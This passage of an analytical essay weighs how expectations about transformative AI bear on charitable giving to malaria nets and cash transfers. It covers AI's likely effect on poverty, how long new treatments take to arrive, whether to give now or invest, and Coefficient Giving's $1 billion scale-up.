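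A more speculative worry is that superintelligence might shape the distant future according to the combined wishes of everyone then alive, and that adding one person's wishes could make the result worse. Nardo saw no reason to expect a child saved from malaria to have worse wishes than average. If influence depended on wealth instead, giving people cash would have the same effect as giving them bed nets.

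The commenter who raised this worry had no settled view and feared that "we're basically clueless about the long-run consequences" of most such programmes. This uncertainty applies to cash as much as to nets, so it is no reason to switch between them, but it makes any particular value of M hard to defend. A donor who therefore sets M at 1 still has to allow for catastrophe, because a 10% chance that everyone dies within ten years reduces the value of saving a young child by about 8%.

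## Would AI end poverty anyway, and should donors give sooner?

Nets and cash transfers can look like a stopgap if AI is about to end malaria and poverty. For that to happen, AI would have to invent the medicines and make economies grow, the poorest people would have to share in the gains, and it would all have to happen soon. Any of these predictions could be wrong even if the others are right, and the timing should matter most to a donor deciding what to do this year.

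### The optimistic case

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and was an early donor to GiveWell, describes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) what might follow from AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that scientists often make them later than they could have. For example, they knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that a century's progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

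He is also optimistic about getting the results to poor countries. A malaria vaccine that works after one dose would be much easier to deliver than repeated treatment, and genetically altered mosquitoes might wipe out the species that carry the disease without anyone reaching every household. He thinks roughly half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI.

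Amodei is less sure about incomes. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in developing countries, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he still expects very fast growth but warns that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He also writes that powerful AI is likely within a year or two if current trends continue.

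Even on his dates, half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries only between about 2032 and 2038. Poverty would take longer to end. Amodei puts GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000. If that grew 20% a year, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, before allowing for population growth. A Kenyan family living on $650 per person, like those GiveDirectly supports, would have about $1,600 per person after five years if it shared equally in the growth. The family would be much better off but still poor, and a cash transfer made at the start would have delivered most of its benefit by then.

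### Would the poorest people share in the gains?

Jamie Elsey and Ruby Emerson are less hopeful in Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026). They draw on three traditions in development economics to ask what keeps poor countries poor and whether AI would help.

AI looks most useful to economists who emphasise geographic causes of poverty, such as disease, heat, bad soil and distance from ports. It could improve weather forecasts, breed hardier crops and speed up the search for drugs against neglected tropical diseases, which cause roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. But companies will keep looking for drugs that sell unless someone pays them to work on these diseases, and a new diagnostic test is of little use without a clinic and trained staff. Advances like these may also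 improve lives without making a country much more productive. The mobile-money service M-Pesa reduced poverty in East Africa and helped families through hard times, but the evidence that mobile money raised productivity is much weaker.

Other economists blame poverty on bad institutions, especially governments that a small elite runs for its own benefit. AI could help a well-run tax office catch fraud, but it could also help an authoritarian government watch its citizens and control what they read. That might keep the government in power more cheaply than building schools and clinics would. Elites who can automate work also have less reason to want a healthy, educated workforce. And demand for the minerals used in AI hardware could enrich those elites, as rare-earth mining did in Myanmar, where it boomed after the 2021 coup and helped finance the regime.

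Countries have most reliably grown rich by moving farm workers into manufacturing for export, where low wages gave them an advantage. Economists who study trade worry that automation in rich countries could remove that advantage, while AI also takes over the call-centre work, data entry and basic coding that some economists had hoped could replace factory jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that automation could reverse what developing countries gained from half a century of trade.

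Elsey and Emerson conclude that an optimistic case requires three conditions to all be true: geography is the main obstacle to development, AI doesn't make institutions much worse, and manufacturing remains a way out of poverty or is replaced by something as good. They see reasons to doubt each condition, and think it more likely that health will partially improve while most of the productivity gains go to already productive economies.

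The conditions are about long-run growth, so they weaken the claim that AI will end poverty more than the claim that it will end malaria, which a country can eliminate while staying poor. Elsey and Emerson also say they aren't focusing on superintelligence, which limits how far they disagree with Amodei. An AI that could plan supply chains and train health workers might get around many of the obstacles they describe, though it would have more trouble with a government that didn't want its help. Amodei himself lists corruption and weak institutions among the difficulties.

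Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is preparing for several outcomes at once. In a 2026 call for proposals, its programme officer Deena Mousa sketched four:

- AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years, and the difficulty becomes approving and distributing the treatments.
- AI speeds up drug design but not laboratory work, clinical trials or manufacturing.
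- Economic growth becomes explosive, so that ending poverty is technically possible, but nobody guarantees that the poor get a share.
- AI removes a rung of the development ladder by bringing factories back to rich countries and automating the services that poor countries export.

Several of these could happen together. AI might produce a cheap malaria vaccine and also cause the factories where the vaccinated children would later have worked to close. Nets would then eventually become unnecessary, but cash transfers would stay useful for decades, and GiveWell's 1.7% annual discount for rising incomes would be too high.

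Mousa wants some applicants to start on things that take years to build, such as the capacity to run clinical trials in poor countries. She doesn't expect applicants to work out which future is coming.

### How long do new treatments take to arrive?

Artesunate, now the recommended first treatment for severe malaria, took 33 years to get from development to the World Health Organization's (WHO) list of quality-assured medicines. According to Rethink Priorities' *Historical Global Health R&D “hits”*, Guilin Pharmaceutical developed the drug in 1977, but the first large trial didn't start until 2003. That trial found that fewer patients died on artesunate than on quinine, and a second confirmed that it worked in African children. The WHO listed the injectable form in November 2010. Inventing the drug was quick compared with the wait for proper testing, and philanthropists paid for the most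 important trials.

The first malaria vaccine spread faster once countries began using it. A pilot started in Ghana in 2019 (Geddes, *7 things you need to know about the state of malaria today*, 2025), and WHO recommended the vaccine in October 2021. By August 2026, 25 African countries had added malaria vaccines to their childhood vaccination programmes (allAfrica, *Five Years On From First Vaccine, Fight Against Malaria Sees Progress*, 2026). Researchers who followed the rollout in 158 areas of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi for 46 months estimated that it prevented about one in eight deaths among young children. Getting from the pilot to 25 countries took seven years, not counting the earlier trials.

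AI has not yet removed the wait for trials. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had begun the final stage of testing rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. A drug that AI invents in 2027 would probably take longer because it would have to go through the earlier trials too.

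Drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, but regulators can move faster. Amodei points out that they approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he expects AI to produce drugs so effective that small, quick trials can prove they work. But he warns that without reform, a flood of new candidates will "jam or overload" the system.

Technology also spreads faster than it used to. The Center for Global Development's *Robots and Economic Development* cites research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri Ferrer, who found that steamships took 131 years to spread from England to Indonesia, while the personal computer reached Vietnam in 11 years. Spreading an AI-designed malaria vaccine in five to ten years would therefore be fast but believable, and doing it in two would be extraordinary.

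Some children still lack treatments that have existed for decades. A recent Coefficient Giving grant pays for teams to visit communities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo where children have had few or no routine vaccinations. A better vaccine would still have to reach these communities.

### What does a five-year wait cost?

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025), slightly more than the year before. About 579,000 of them died in Africa, and about three-quarters of those were children under five. If a decisive cure arrives in five years and deaths stay at this level until then, malaria will kill about 3 million people before the cure arrives, including more than 2 million African children under five.

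Those deaths occur despite the tools people already use. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports that those tools, including better nets and vaccines, helped prevent about a million deaths in 2024. If donors and governments stopped providing them because they expected AI to solve the problem, malaria could kill nearly 8 million people over five years.

No single donor decides whether all of that happens. But GiveWell estimates that nets save a life for every $4,300 to $5,000 spent, so $1 million would save 200 or more people. A cure in 2035 would come too late for most of them.

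Malaria would have to disappear very soon to make a donation to nets pointless. Suppose the nets are hung two years after the donation and lose their protective power at the rate GiveWell assumes for one common brand. If malaria vanished from the area three years after the donation, the nets would have provided 43% of their total protection. They would have provided 77% if it vanished after four years, and almost all of it if it vanished after five.

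### Why might the end of need be a reason to give now?

A donor who expects poverty to end can only help poor people before it does. ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who had pledged to give to charity, argued in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* that the money does more good now. If superintelligence goes horribly, the biologist won't be alive to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help very badly.

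The alternative is to invest the money and give more later. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if

(1 + return) × (1 − chance that the need ends that year) > 1 + rise in the cost of doing good.

If a donor's money earns 5% a year and the cost of saving a life stays the same, waiting stops being worthwhile once the yearly chance that the need ends exceeds 4.8%, which means a median of about 14 years until it ends. If the cost rises by 3% a year, the threshold falls to 1.9%, or a median of 36 years. So a donor doesn't need very short timelines to prefer giving now.

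The calculation assumes that money is useless to the donor once the need ends, and that investments earn ordinary returns until then. Caleb Maresca, replying to ScienceMon, questioned both assumptions. AI might replace almost all human labour, leaving people to live on what they own instead of what they earn. Billions of people without savings could then need help just as the owners of capital were getting much richer, and a donor who had saved could do far more for them. If investments return 15% a year, waiting is worthwhile unless the median time until the need ends is less than about five years.

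A commenter on *eleven practical ways to prepare for agi* imagined an extreme case in which $1,000 saved today becomes $1 million by 2040. That would take returns of about 64% a year from the end of 2026. Even a 1% chance of that growth would make saving look about ten times as good as giving now, as long as a dollar still bought as much help in 2040 as it does today.

That last condition seems unlikely to hold. If one donor's savings grow a thousandfold, so do other investors' savings, and modest gifts from a few of them could pay for every cheap way to help. Saving does best if AI makes investors enormously rich but leaves billions of people poor, and hardly any other investors do much to help them. That could happen, but a donor who saves their whole giving budget is betting on a narrow set of circumstances.

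In another reply, Tristan Cook said he thought capital probably wouldn't be useful after AGI. He thought the most likely outcome was human extinction or loss of control, and suspected that even in most good outcomes the world would be too strange for today's savings to matter much. The commenter on the other post was also unsure whether money would keep its value. A donor who takes Maresca's worry seriously could save part of the money and give most of it now.

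### Coefficient Giving's $1 billion

Coefficient Giving is the clearest recent case of a funder speeding up. In July it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly doubling the total it had committed over the previous decade. The money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives expected future funding as the main reason for the increase. Coefficient thinks Good Ventures and other donors will have much more to give in the coming years. When they do, they will use up the cheapest ways of saving lives, so a dollar should save more lives today than it will then. Charities also need time to hire staff and move into new regions before they can spend much larger sums well.

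AI was a secondary reason. Coefficient's leaders have different timelines, but they and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for this kind of giving. The more likely this is and the sooner it could happen, the more reason there is to spend a fixed pot of money faster. Good Ventures' long-standing preference for spending sooner was another reason.

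The decision is therefore weak evidence of what short timelines alone would lead a funder to do. Coefficient calls it a one-off surge, and future funding depends on what it calls "some extremely volatile assets". In September it wrote in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that future funding was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

Coefficient also halved its funding bar for global health and wellbeing. It had required each dollar to do as much good as giving about $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and it now requires about $1,000. For health programmes, the new bar allows paying up to $100 for a year of healthy life. Coefficient converts this to roughly 4.5 in the multiples GiveWell uses. GiveWell had lowered its own bar from 8 to 6 earlier in the year.

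For other donors, a lower bar means the last dollar GiveWell directs does less good than before, about three-quarters as much if the bar is a fair guide. Coefficient still thinks giving this year is better than giving next year, because the charities need to grow before the expected money arrives.

### What if a gift only frees up a large funder's money?

Cook modelled a further problem for small donors in 2022. Suppose a large funder will make sure a programme gets all the money it can use this year. A small donor who gives the programme $1 then leaves the funder with an extra $1 to spend later. If AGI makes money useless before the funder spends that dollar, the small gift will have achieved nothing.

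In Cook's model the funder spends the same amount every year until its money runs out. If that takes 20 years and AGI arrives in 10, the funder will have spent half its money, so the small gift is worth half its apparent value. The table shows the share of a gift's apparent value that remains.

| Funder's yearly spending, as a share of its starting money | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 20 years |
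|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Cook applied the model to Open Philanthropy, which he estimated had been spending 2% to 5% of its assets a year. It was aiming for 8% to 10%, and he gave it about a one in five chance of reaching that rate. With a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2039, small gifts to GiveWell's top charities kept 55% of their apparent value. Moving those dates to 2027 and 2030 lowered the figure to about 35%. Giving the funder some time after AGI arrived to spend its remaining assets raised the result by only about five percentage points.

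Cook advised supporting programmes just below the large funder's bar, at about 5 to 7 times cash, because the funder wouldn't have paid for them. Coefficient's bar is now about 4.5 times cash and GiveWell's is 6, so most of those programmes may now qualify for large funders' money, though multiples from different years aren't exactly comparable. A small donor following his reasoning today would have to choose programmes below the current bars, where each dollar does less good.

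Faster spending should also shrink the loss he worried about. In the table, if AGI is ten years away, a small gift is worth twice as much when the funder spends 10% of its resources a year instead of 5%. But Coefficient is spending more partly because it expects more money to come in. If its resources grow as fast as its spending, it will leave just as large a share unspent when AGI arrives, and the small donor's discount won't change.

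The effect of a small gift also depends on what Coefficient does with the money it frees up. Coefficient tries to keep its own bar and GiveWell's roughly equal, so extra donations to GiveWell could lead it to spend more on its other health programmes instead of saving the money. Money spent on those programmes this year helps people before AGI arrives, and the small donor loses only the difference in impact between those programmes and the one they gave to.
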